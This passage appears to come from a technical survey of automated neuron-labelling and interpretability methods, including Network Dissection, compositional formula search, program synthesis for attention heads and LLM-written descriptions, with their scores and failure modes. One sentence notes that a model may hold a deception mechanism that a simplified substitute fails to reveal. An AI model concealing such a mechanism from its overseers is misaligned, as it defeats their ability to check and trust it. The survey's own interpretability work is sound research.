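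Even with a perfect list, the probing dataset may lack the images that would reveal what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng also tested this, by keeping the 1,000 class names but replacing the ImageNet images with CIFAR-100's small pictures, which include no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy fell from 95 to 46 per cent. Network Dissection cannot return a concept that never appears in its dataset, because that concept's IoU is always zero.

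CLIP-Dissect did surprisingly well, although most of its dog and bird labels were wrong. It found the right breed for 46 of 118 units that detect dog breeds, and the right species for 22 of 59 that detect birds. It labelled two heron units correctly using only pictures of things such as dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably CLIP rated the images that slightly activated these units as slightly similar to herons.

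A few relevant images may not be enough either. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score measured on a probing dataset can be from its true value. For the AUC of one label, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept. Each class in INVERT's dataset has 50 images out of 50,000, so $\rho$ is 0.001. At 95 per cent confidence the bound is 0.19, which is large when chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Covering all 1,473 labels at once, if every one were this rare, would raise it to 0.33. This is a worst-case figure and the typical error is probably much smaller, but a rare concept can plausibly win or lose by luck.

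Sometimes the label list lacks the right concept and the dataset lacks images of it. INVERT labelled a unit in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Earlier work had found that such networks respond to Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks, 50 with Latin ones, and a label for each group. INVERT then labelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Nothing in the original output indicated watermarks, and the correction depended on researchers who already suspected them.

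The third problem is that a unit can respond to several things but receive one label. Bau and colleagues' method keeps only the top label for each unit, yet they found a GoogLeNet unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, half on horses and half on dogs, and each animal covers 1,000 pixels in the dataset. Both labels score 500/1,500 = 0.33, so a difference of a few pixels decides which one the unit gets. A second unit, active on 500 horse pixels and 500 random background pixels, would also score 0.33 for "horse". The full set of scores would distinguish the two units, since only the first also scores 0.33 for "dog", but a single label omits that second score.

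Mixtures can affect CLIP-Dissect differently. SoftWPMI adds up logarithms across a unit's top images, so one very poor fit greatly lowers a label's score. A word that fits half the images very well can therefore score lower than a vague word that fits all of them a little.

### The case for a fixed list

Despite these problems, a fixed list makes results easy to compare. Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet on scenes after it had been trained on objects, and compared the labels of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer before and after. Of these, 139 kept their concept, while one changed from white dogs to waterfalls. With free-text descriptions, they would first have had to decide whether "a white dog" and "pale furry animals" meant the same thing.

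The list's biases also affect comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained on scenes matched more distinct concepts than those trained on ImageNet's objects, and suggested that recognising a scene requires detecting many objects. But Oikarinen and Weng point out that Broden lacks the ImageNet class names, so an ImageNet network with separate units for a dozen dog breeds might be counted as detecting only one concept, "dog". Both explanations may be partly right.

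Label retrieval can also be very fast. On one graphics processor, CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for the sentence-writing method of Hernandez and colleagues. Much of that speed comes from CLIP rather than the fixed list, since Network Dissection also uses a fixed list and took more than four hours. INVERT also requires more computation than CLIP-Dissect, according to *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating neuron descriptions.

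Perhaps the best argument for a fixed list is that anyone with the same network, images and list can check the results by recomputing every score, including those of the labels that were not chosen. INVERT also provides a significance test for whether a unit's activations differ between images with and without the concept. The test correctly rejected a deliberately poor label for one unit. However, passing it is weak evidence for a label chosen by searching the list. If a unit responded at random, about 74 of the 1,473 labels would still pass at the usual 5 per cent level, and the chosen label would almost certainly be among them.

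Yan and colleagues check whether a label survives changes to the probing dataset. They create 100 datasets of the same size as the original by sampling its images with replacement, and label the unit on each. They then return a set of labels, adding the most frequent first until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included odd abstractions such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". However, CLIP-Dissect also suggested "birding" for a unit where Network Dissection had missed that concept.

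Yan and colleagues prove that the set contains the right concept with a certain probability, provided that the concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same images. If the original dataset contains no Chinese watermarks, neither will the resampled ones, and "African chameleon" could score highest in every run.

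## Searching for a formula or program that matches the behaviour

A unit that responds to both horses and dogs can get only one label from a list of single concepts, although "horse or dog" would describe it better. There are far too many such combinations to list in advance, so program synthesis builds them during the search. It needs a language of expressions, a score for how well an expression reproduces the observed behaviour, and a procedure for finding expressions that score well. The L* algorithm fits this description, with automata as its expressions. For image classifiers and language models, researchers mostly generate many expressions and keep the best.

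### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) treats describing a neuron as program synthesis. Each candidate description is a formula that joins concepts from Network Dissection's dataset with AND, OR and NOT, and is true or false at every pixel. As in Network Dissection, the score is the intersection over union (IoU) between the pixels where the description is true and the 0.5 per cent of pixels where the neuron is most active.

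This lets the search distinguish the two units from the earlier example, which both score 0.33 for "horse". "Horse OR dog" is true on 2,000 pixels. It scores 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for the unit active on 500 horse pixels and 500 dog pixels, but only 500/2,500 = 0.2 for the unit active on 500 horse pixels and 500 random background pixels.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts. Joining three different ones in sequence, with OR, AND or AND NOT at each step, already gives about 12 billion formulas. They therefore use *beam search*, which keeps only a few candidates at each length:

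1. Score every single concept and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept and every connective, and score the results (about 33,000 formulas).
3. Keep the best ten of the new formulas and extend them again.
4. Stop at the maximum length and return the formula with the highest score.

This search was run on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. This is a 68 per cent improvement, but the fit is still loose, because only about a tenth of the pixels covered by either the unit or the formula are covered by both.

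Longer formulas match unit 106 better. Its best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while the best formula of three concepts scores 0.12 and the best of ten scores 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball grounds, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, but excludes football fields and railings. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, perhaps with football fields as an exception, so someone who had only the label "bullring" would not expect it to respond to a tennis court.

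Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31 per cent were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as several kinds of tower, and ten had formulas that narrowed a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The other 28 seemed to detect a visual pattern that the words did not name. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails.

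The dataset has no concept for vertical rails, so the formula lists things that have them, and a reader has to notice the shared feature. A reader who missed it would have counted the unit as polysemantic, so the 31 per cent figure depends partly on how perceptive the readers were.

Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. With single concepts, 15 units shared the label "pool table", and only 42 per cent of the labels belonged to just one unit. With three concepts, 97 per cent of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are specialised. But with billions of formulas available, two units that do much the same thing can easily get different ones. For example, three units got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two got "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which count as separate concepts.

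### Well-explained neurons that make mistakes

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language model trained on natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The basic concepts are facts about words, such as "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'" or "the two sentences share more than 75 per cent of their words".

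The image classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with a higher IoU, meaning neurons whose formulas fit them more closely (a correlation of 0.31). In the language model, the correlation was −0.60, so the model tended to do worse when its better-explained neurons were active. Whether one sentence follows from another rarely depends on a few words alone, so a neuron that closely fits a short formula about words is probably using a shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

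These formulas also helped predict new mistakes. Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", which follows from it. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. The model answered "contradiction". In the image classifier, pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the predicted scene to "clean room", because a neuron that makes that answer more likely also responds to ice and igloos.

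These cases are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas used the networks' weights to see which answer each neuron favoured. Still, correct predictions about newly made inputs are useful evidence that a formula describes more than the images or sentences used to find it.

### Weaker activations

A formula for the top 0.5 per cent of activations does not describe the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each unit's activations into five ranges and search for a separate three-concept formula for each. To speed up the search, they first estimate the highest IoU each formula could have, and skip those that cannot be the best. On average, this cut the number of formulas they had to score in full from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

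One unit's formulas described streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless all five of its formulas were related. About 85 per cent of units were polysemantic by this count, compared with 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. They warn that this count is subjective too.

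The weakest activations got the best scores, with an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. But most of their formulas were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. In untrained networks, the search gave formulas of this kind for every activation range. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that these are default answers, which the search returns when the activations have no pattern.

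A short calculation shows why the search ends up there. If a unit is active at random on a share $p$ of pixels, and a formula is true on a share $q$, their IoU will be close to

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

For a random unit active on a fraction $p$ of pixels, the expected IoU with a formula true on a fraction $q$ increases with $q$ and reaches $p$ when the formula is true everywhere. The highest-scoring formula for a random unit is therefore the broadest one available, and a union of common colours covers many pixels. A formula that is true everywhere scores 0.3 for a random unit active on 30 per cent of pixels, but only 0.005 for one active on 0.5 per cent, so comparing IoUs across activation ranges of different sizes is misleading.

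### Optimal search

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards concepts that score poorly alone but would score well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that extensions of each partial formula can reach. It discards a partial formula only if the upper limit is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach, so it never discards the best one. With about 1,200 concepts and formulas of up to three concepts, it took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

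Beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9 per cent of the units in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in an AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet-161. The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher. Among the affected ResNet-18 units, they raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. Poor searching is therefore not the main reason these formulas fit loosely.

Sometimes the two searches found formulas with the same score but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas disagree only about ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has no pictures of those. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore call that part of the first formula unverified. No score computed on this dataset could distinguish the two formulas, though adding a picture of a ball pit in a dining room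 might make that possible.

### Open vocabularies

The search can use only concepts that are marked in the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead of human annotators to mark where each concept appears, and the user types the list of concepts. On a scene classifier, this gave an average IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activations, compared with 0.070 for human annotations.

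The two versions have similar scores but often give different descriptions. For the strongest activations, they shared only 56 per cent of their concepts. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Because the two versions measure overlap with different masks, a higher IoU in this comparison does not necessarily mean a more accurate description.

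The main benefit comes when no suitable annotated dataset exists. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a network trained to distinguish bird species. When the search used human-annotated pictures of everyday scenes, it returned concepts such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). These scores are high for this method, and the units may have responded to pool tables in those pictures, but we learn little from this about how the network classifies birds. On average, 100 participants rated the relevance of these descriptions at 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for descriptions built from bird pictures and a list of bird-related concepts.

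Users can also add a missing concept and search again. One unit in the scene classifier first got a description involving brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. Its images suggested shop windows, which were not on the concept list, and adding shop-related concepts raised the score. A poor suggestion does little harm because the search drops concepts that lower the score. But someone has to think of the right concept first, as with the Chinese watermarks that INVERT had labelled "African chameleon".

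### Python programs for attention heads

Mu and Andreas asked whether formulas could eventually replace the neurons they describe. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, try something similar with attention heads and Python programs. For each token in a text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can take information from. The behaviour to describe is a table of these weights, with a row and a column for each token. A program has to produce this table from the text alone.

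For each head, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record the head's weights.
2. List the largest 2.5 per cent of the weights in a prompt, and ask a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) to write a Python function that reproduces the pattern. The function can use standard software for analysing grammar.
3. Run the function and score its table against the real one. A function that does not run scores zero.
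4. Show the language model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.

The score is a form of IoU for weights. If $A_{ij}$ is the real weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's prediction, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

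Suppose a head always gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, while the program gives all of its weight to the first. In each row where these are different tokens, the smaller of the two weights for each token add up to 0.8 and the larger add up to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 0.67. An IoU of 0.79 corresponds to the head and the program placing about 88 per cent of their weight on the same tokens.

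Hayes and colleagues produced 1,664 programs in this way, one for each head in four models, for about $150. When they tried the programs on other heads in the same model, they found that a head's own program was rarely the best match. Another program did better for 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of those in TinyLlama. The table shows the average IoUs. The paper gives different averages for the best programs in two places and does not reconcile them.

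| Model | Heads | Head's own program | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not tested | not given | 0.79 |
| BERT-base | 144 | not tested | not given | lower than the others |

The low scores of the programs written for TinyLlama's own heads suggest that the language model often described a head wrongly even after reading its examples. Most of the final match comes from choosing among hundreds of programs, so the method is in effect label retrieval from a list of programs that a language model wrote.

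BERT may be harder to describe because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In the other three models, many of the best programs attend mainly to the first token. The programs easily beat baselines that attended to random tokens or spread attention evenly across tokens, but a baseline that always attended to the first token would have been harder to beat.

### Replacing a component with its description

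A program that predicts a head's weights can also replace the head. Hayes and colleagues swapped in the program's table while the model was running and left the rest of the network unchanged. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

A replacement test gives stronger evidence than a match between outputs because it counts each error by how much it changes the model's predictions. IoU counts a misplaced weight the same wherever it lands, though a small weight on the right word may matter more than a large weight on the first token. The program also has to supply a value for every token, so matching only the head's most striking behaviour isn't enough.

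Replacement still needs a baseline, because many heads can be removed without much effect. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads starting with those whose programs had the highest IoU, and compared this with deleting the same heads. They report an average perplexity increase as low as 16 per cent with a quarter of the heads replaced. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacement did better than deletion at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. They suggest that the heads with the best-matching programs mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

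Replacing the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent. Deleting the same heads did much less damage, so outperforming the wrong programs is only weak evidence that a program matches its head.

Natural-language descriptions have done worse than programs in a similar test, though on a different kind of component. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) approximated one layer of a small language model with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at each token. They generated a one-sentence description of each feature, then had another language model predict from the description and the text how active the feature would be. When they put these predictions into the network, the network performed about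 as badly as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros.

The main problem was false positives. Wrongly predicting activity in just 1 per cent of the inactive features adds more than 300 false activations to the 32 real ones, and the actual false positive rate was around 20 per cent. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions to match the features' usual levels of activation, which removed many false positives but also many correct predictions. A description that is good enough to identify a feature's examples may therefore be much too vague to replace the feature.

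Even a program that passes a replacement test may not share the component's mechanism, since any program with the same outputs would pass. White-box methods give more direct evidence of mechanism. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) convert trained recurrent networks into finite-state machines and then into Python code, which solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates a transformer's computations into a programming language designed to mirror them, and often obtains a short, readable program.

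### When a good match misleads

A search can only return rules that its language can express. Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" out of their language. If a unit responded to lamps only when they hung above a table, the search might return "lamp AND dining room". That rule could score well on the probing dataset, but it would be wrong about a lamp in the corner of a dining room.

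Making the language richer brings a different problem, overfitting. Increasing the maximum length adds formulas without removing any, so the highest possible score can only rise or stay the same. La Rosa and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore raise the IoU just by allowing longer formulas. Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts give about 5 × 10³⁴ formulas of length ten. In the sampling bound for a finite list of rules, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is 7 for single concepts and 80 for formulas of length ten, so with the same images, a ten-concept formula is more likely to fit accidental details. Mu and Andreas computed their scores on the images used for the search, so some of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 may be due to overfitting.

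A short formula can also score well without explaining much. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's language model had an IoU of 0.586, higher than the scores of the neurons with clear shortcuts. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis. Almost any pair of sentences meets these conditions, so the formula probably scores well because the neuron is often active. Mu and Andreas mark the neuron's function as unclear.

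Even a close match may hold only for inputs like those in the dataset. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, then simplified the part that finds the matching opening bracket. One simplification kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine attention. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's.

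Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token, which is close to the rule a programmer would write. It matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model was right slightly more often. A simplified model can therefore make the original look more reliable than it is.

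Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on exact rules, such as matching brackets, although these seem best suited to description by a program. The study's simplifications used the models' internals, but programs inferred from outputs face the same risk. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may still have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified substitute.

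Hayes and colleagues wrote their programs using simple stories, then tested them on unfamiliar text by measuring how well the altered models answered multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of the heads with programs caused no significant loss of accuracy. But deleting the same heads preserved accuracy almost as well until about half were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. The programs did better than deletion only when more heads were replaced, and by then accuracy was already falling. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

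## Models that write descriptions from examples

Mu and Andreas's search described one unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because its concept list had no entry for vertical rails. A learned interpreter, which takes a unit's exemplars and generates free text, can produce "vertical rails" directly. Early interpreters were image-captioning networks trained on human-written descriptions. Most later ones are general-purpose language models that researchers prompt or train further for the task.

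### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced a method called MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). Hernandez and colleagues first collected example descriptions of units by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw 15 images that strongly activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence about what the regions showed. Three workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven vision networks.

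On these sentences they trained a captioning model and a small language model. The captioning model looks at a set of exemplars $E$ and estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe them as $d$. The language model sees no images. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidates that the captioning model considers likely, and returns the one with the highest value of

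$$\log p(d \mid E) - w \log p(d),$$

where $w$ is a weight. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit, as SoftWPMI does in CLIP-Dissect.

Suppose $w$ is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, so scores are in bits. A generic phrase has a probability of 0.20 given the exemplars and 0.10 for units in general. The exemplars make it twice as likely, so it scores 1 bit. A specific phrase has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005. It is less likely than the generic phrase in both cases, but the exemplars make it ten times as likely, so it scores 3.3 bits and is chosen.

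Hernandez and colleagues set $w$ to 0.2, because at full weight the method avoids common words such as "the" and writes clumsy phrases. The lower weight makes the descriptions more readable but also more generic. In this example, the generic phrase would score −1.7 at 0.2 and the specific one −2.8. The specific phrase scores higher only if $w$ is above about 0.46.

MILAN was tested by training it on all the networks except one, then comparing its descriptions of the remaining network's units with the workers' sentences. The comparison used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. A higher score means MILAN's descriptions were closer to the workers'.

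| Held-out network | Formula search | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet (Places365) | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 (Places365) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Even a small penalty on generic phrases helped in all four networks. The near-zero scores for Mu and Andreas's formulas are less informative, because a string of ANDs and ORs would look unlike a human sentence even if it described the unit perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the low scores to a smaller vocabulary and to the length of the formulas.

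The workers' sentences are also an unreliable standard. On the same four networks, the average agreement between workers was only 0.17 to 0.27, lower than MILAN's agreement with them. This is probably because MILAN's descriptions were shorter, not because it understood the images better than people did. Its descriptions of new units averaged 2.7 tokens, compared with 4.5 for the workers, and a short, typical phrase can be fairly close to three different sentences at once.

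MILAN transfers better to some networks than to others. Trained only on AlexNet units, it scored 0.28 on ResNet units, little worse than the 0.28 and 0.35 it scored after training on other units from the same ResNets. Trained on convolutional networks, it scored 0.34 on a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. But on units from networks that generate images, a version trained only on classifiers scored 0.34, while versions trained on generators scored about 0.5. Hernandez and colleagues call these tests a sanity check, not direct evidence that the descriptions are useful.

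Later methods replaced MILAN's captioning model with larger pretrained ones. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, connected a vision network to a pretrained language model and trained the connection on MILAN's data. DeVil's average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN, but an existing image captioner trained on the same data reached 0.381. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) combines general-purpose models without any training. Evaluators chose its description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competitor's. Its lead over MILAN on output units depends heavily on the measure. *Quantitative Evaluations*, from the method's project page, reports a lead of 0.18 on one measure of similarity in meaning and 0.008 on BERTScore.

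### Prompting a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the details of the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
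2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to a second copy of GPT-4 (the *simulator*), which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's *simulation score*.

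They applied this to all 307,200 neurons. Most of the explanations had low simulation scores, with an average of about 0.15, and even a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. The OpenAI team reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people.

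Explanations of a neuron's behaviour scored higher when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and the explanation was revised after running the neuron on them. More capable explainer models also produced higher-scoring explanations, though progress was slow. Explanations scored much lower for neurons in larger subject models.

The choice of units may have been part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to explain. They explained a random direction, adjusted it so that its activations fitted the explanation better, and repeated the process. In one layer, this raised the average score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718. These directions were chosen for their high scores, so the figure does not show how much of the network's behaviour they account for.

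Researchers later turned to features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be easier to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that one public collection, for two modest-sized models, would need tens of millions of explanations. The prompts also became simpler. Bills and colleagues had listed every token with a number from 0 to 10, whereas EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open-source version of the procedure, puts brackets around the active words. In one of its examples the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a language model can easily guess that the unit responds to idioms.

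### Testing each description on new sentences

Bills and colleagues asked a model to predict what a neuron would do, whereas Singh and colleagues ran the function itself on new sentences, some on the proposed topic and some not. Singh's score is the function's average output for on-topic sentences minus its average for off-topic ones, divided by the standard deviation of its outputs on ordinary text.

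They tested this on 54 functions they had built to respond to a known topic, such as sport or mathematics. The table compares the full method with a version that skips the new sentences and keeps a description based on the top phrases alone.

| Setting | With new sentences | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases taken from relevant text | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases taken from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
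| Heavy noise added to the outputs | 68% | 46% |

With less relevant phrases, the success rate fell from 88 to 67 per cent, although the functions and the interpreter were the same. Testing helps most when the outputs are noisy, presumably because noise puts some phrases at the top by accident. Replacing GPT-3 with a 13-billion-parameter model for the summarising step hardly changed the result (87 per cent). But these functions are easier to describe than real units, since each was built to have a single topic. Atkinson and Feucht add that even the "randomly chosen" text came from the same family of datasets as the topics, which may have inflated the results.

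There is no right answer to compare with for components of BERT, an older language model. Singh and colleagues therefore took 31 explanations that people had written in earlier work and scored them in the same way as those from their automated method. The automated explanations scored higher 61 per cent of the time and averaged 1.6 standard deviations, against 1.0 for the human ones. The comparison gives the automated method an advantage, because it writes five candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, whereas the people wrote theirs without knowing about the score.

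### Training the interpreter

A language model often writes a good description on one attempt and a poor one on the next. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responded to fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". One of five descriptions listed the fragments and scored 0.86. Another mentioned "specific capitalized letters" and scored 0.28. A third suggested stability, reliability and questions about quality, apparently because "stable" contains "ab", and scored 0.08.

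Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used this variation to train a better interpreter:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, based on 10 to 20 top texts.
2. A simulator, which they had trained for the purpose, scores each description on 20 new top texts and five random ones.
3. They train GPT-4o-mini to write the winning description directly from the exemplars.
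4. The trained model writes 25 descriptions of every neuron in the network, and the best one goes into a public database.

The average score of the best description follows a power law in the number written, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. GPT-4o-mini trained on the best descriptions scored as well with 50 attempts as the untrained version would with about 150. Choi and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and this open model scored slightly higher still.

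A trained 8-billion-parameter model beat a prompted GPT-4o-mini, the small version of GPT-4o. The comparison did not include the full GPT-4o, so it does not show that training beats prompting a much larger model. The trained interpreters also had an advantage because they learned from descriptions that the same simulator had selected.

One of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand, with access to the simulator, and averaged 0.55, while the trained interpreter averaged 0.61. This comparison may have favoured the interpreter, because the simulator had learned from descriptions much like the interpreter's. When an ordinary prompted model replaced the simulator, the scores were 0.34 for the researcher and 0.38 for the interpreter. The interpreter still scored higher, but it had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the researcher made about three.

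The same descriptions score 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so the rise from the 0.15 that Bills and colleagues reported cannot be taken as a measure of progress. The subject models and texts also differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices.

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered the scores, and so did giving it more than one worked example, although both are common ways to improve a prompt. Choi and colleagues suspect that both make the attempts more alike, but they note that this cannot explain why extra examples lower the scores even with a single attempt.

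Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. At that price, ten million sparse-autoencoder features would cost $460,000.

### Interpreters that read activations directly

Some newer trained interpreters receive no examples. They generate text from the vector that defines a feature inside the network, or from the activations at one point in it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and *SAEExplainer* both use this approach, as did DeViL in its original form, before Dani and colleagues adapted it to MILAN's exemplars. For the same spot in one photograph, DeViL produced "pizza on a wooden table" from a late layer and "a plate of food at the table" from an earlier one.

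An interpreter that reads exemplars describes which inputs make a unit respond, and anyone with query access can check that description. White-box methods that interpret a vector instead describe what information the vector seems to carry, regardless of which inputs produced it.

The two still share some evidence. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained five interpreters, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. It took the target descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, so the interpreters can learn any errors in them. The paper concludes that the skill relies on "privileged access", the advantage a model has in describing itself. If so, an interpreter's size matters less than it does for a model that reads examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) likewise starts from versions of the models it explains,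 partly because their vectors have the right number of dimensions. One of its tests, which is close to that of Singh and colleagues, measures whether texts that a language model writes from the explanation activate the feature.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

An interpreter that has to return one sentence for a polysemantic neuron can name one of the concepts, as MILAN did with the dog faces and the cupcakes, or look for something vague that covers them all. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let it return several descriptions. Their method has four stages, each carried out by a language model with its own instructions or by a standard algorithm:

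1. Read the neuron's top texts and write down every plausible pattern, without trying to choose between them.
2. Split the result into single conditions that could each be proved false.
3. Group conditions with similar meanings. Each group becomes a separate thing to describe.
4. For each group, write a description, score its predictions on held-out text, and revise it in the light of all the earlier attempts and their scores.

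Liu and colleagues tried this on four layers in each of three language models. The table gives the range across the layers.

| Model | Groups per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
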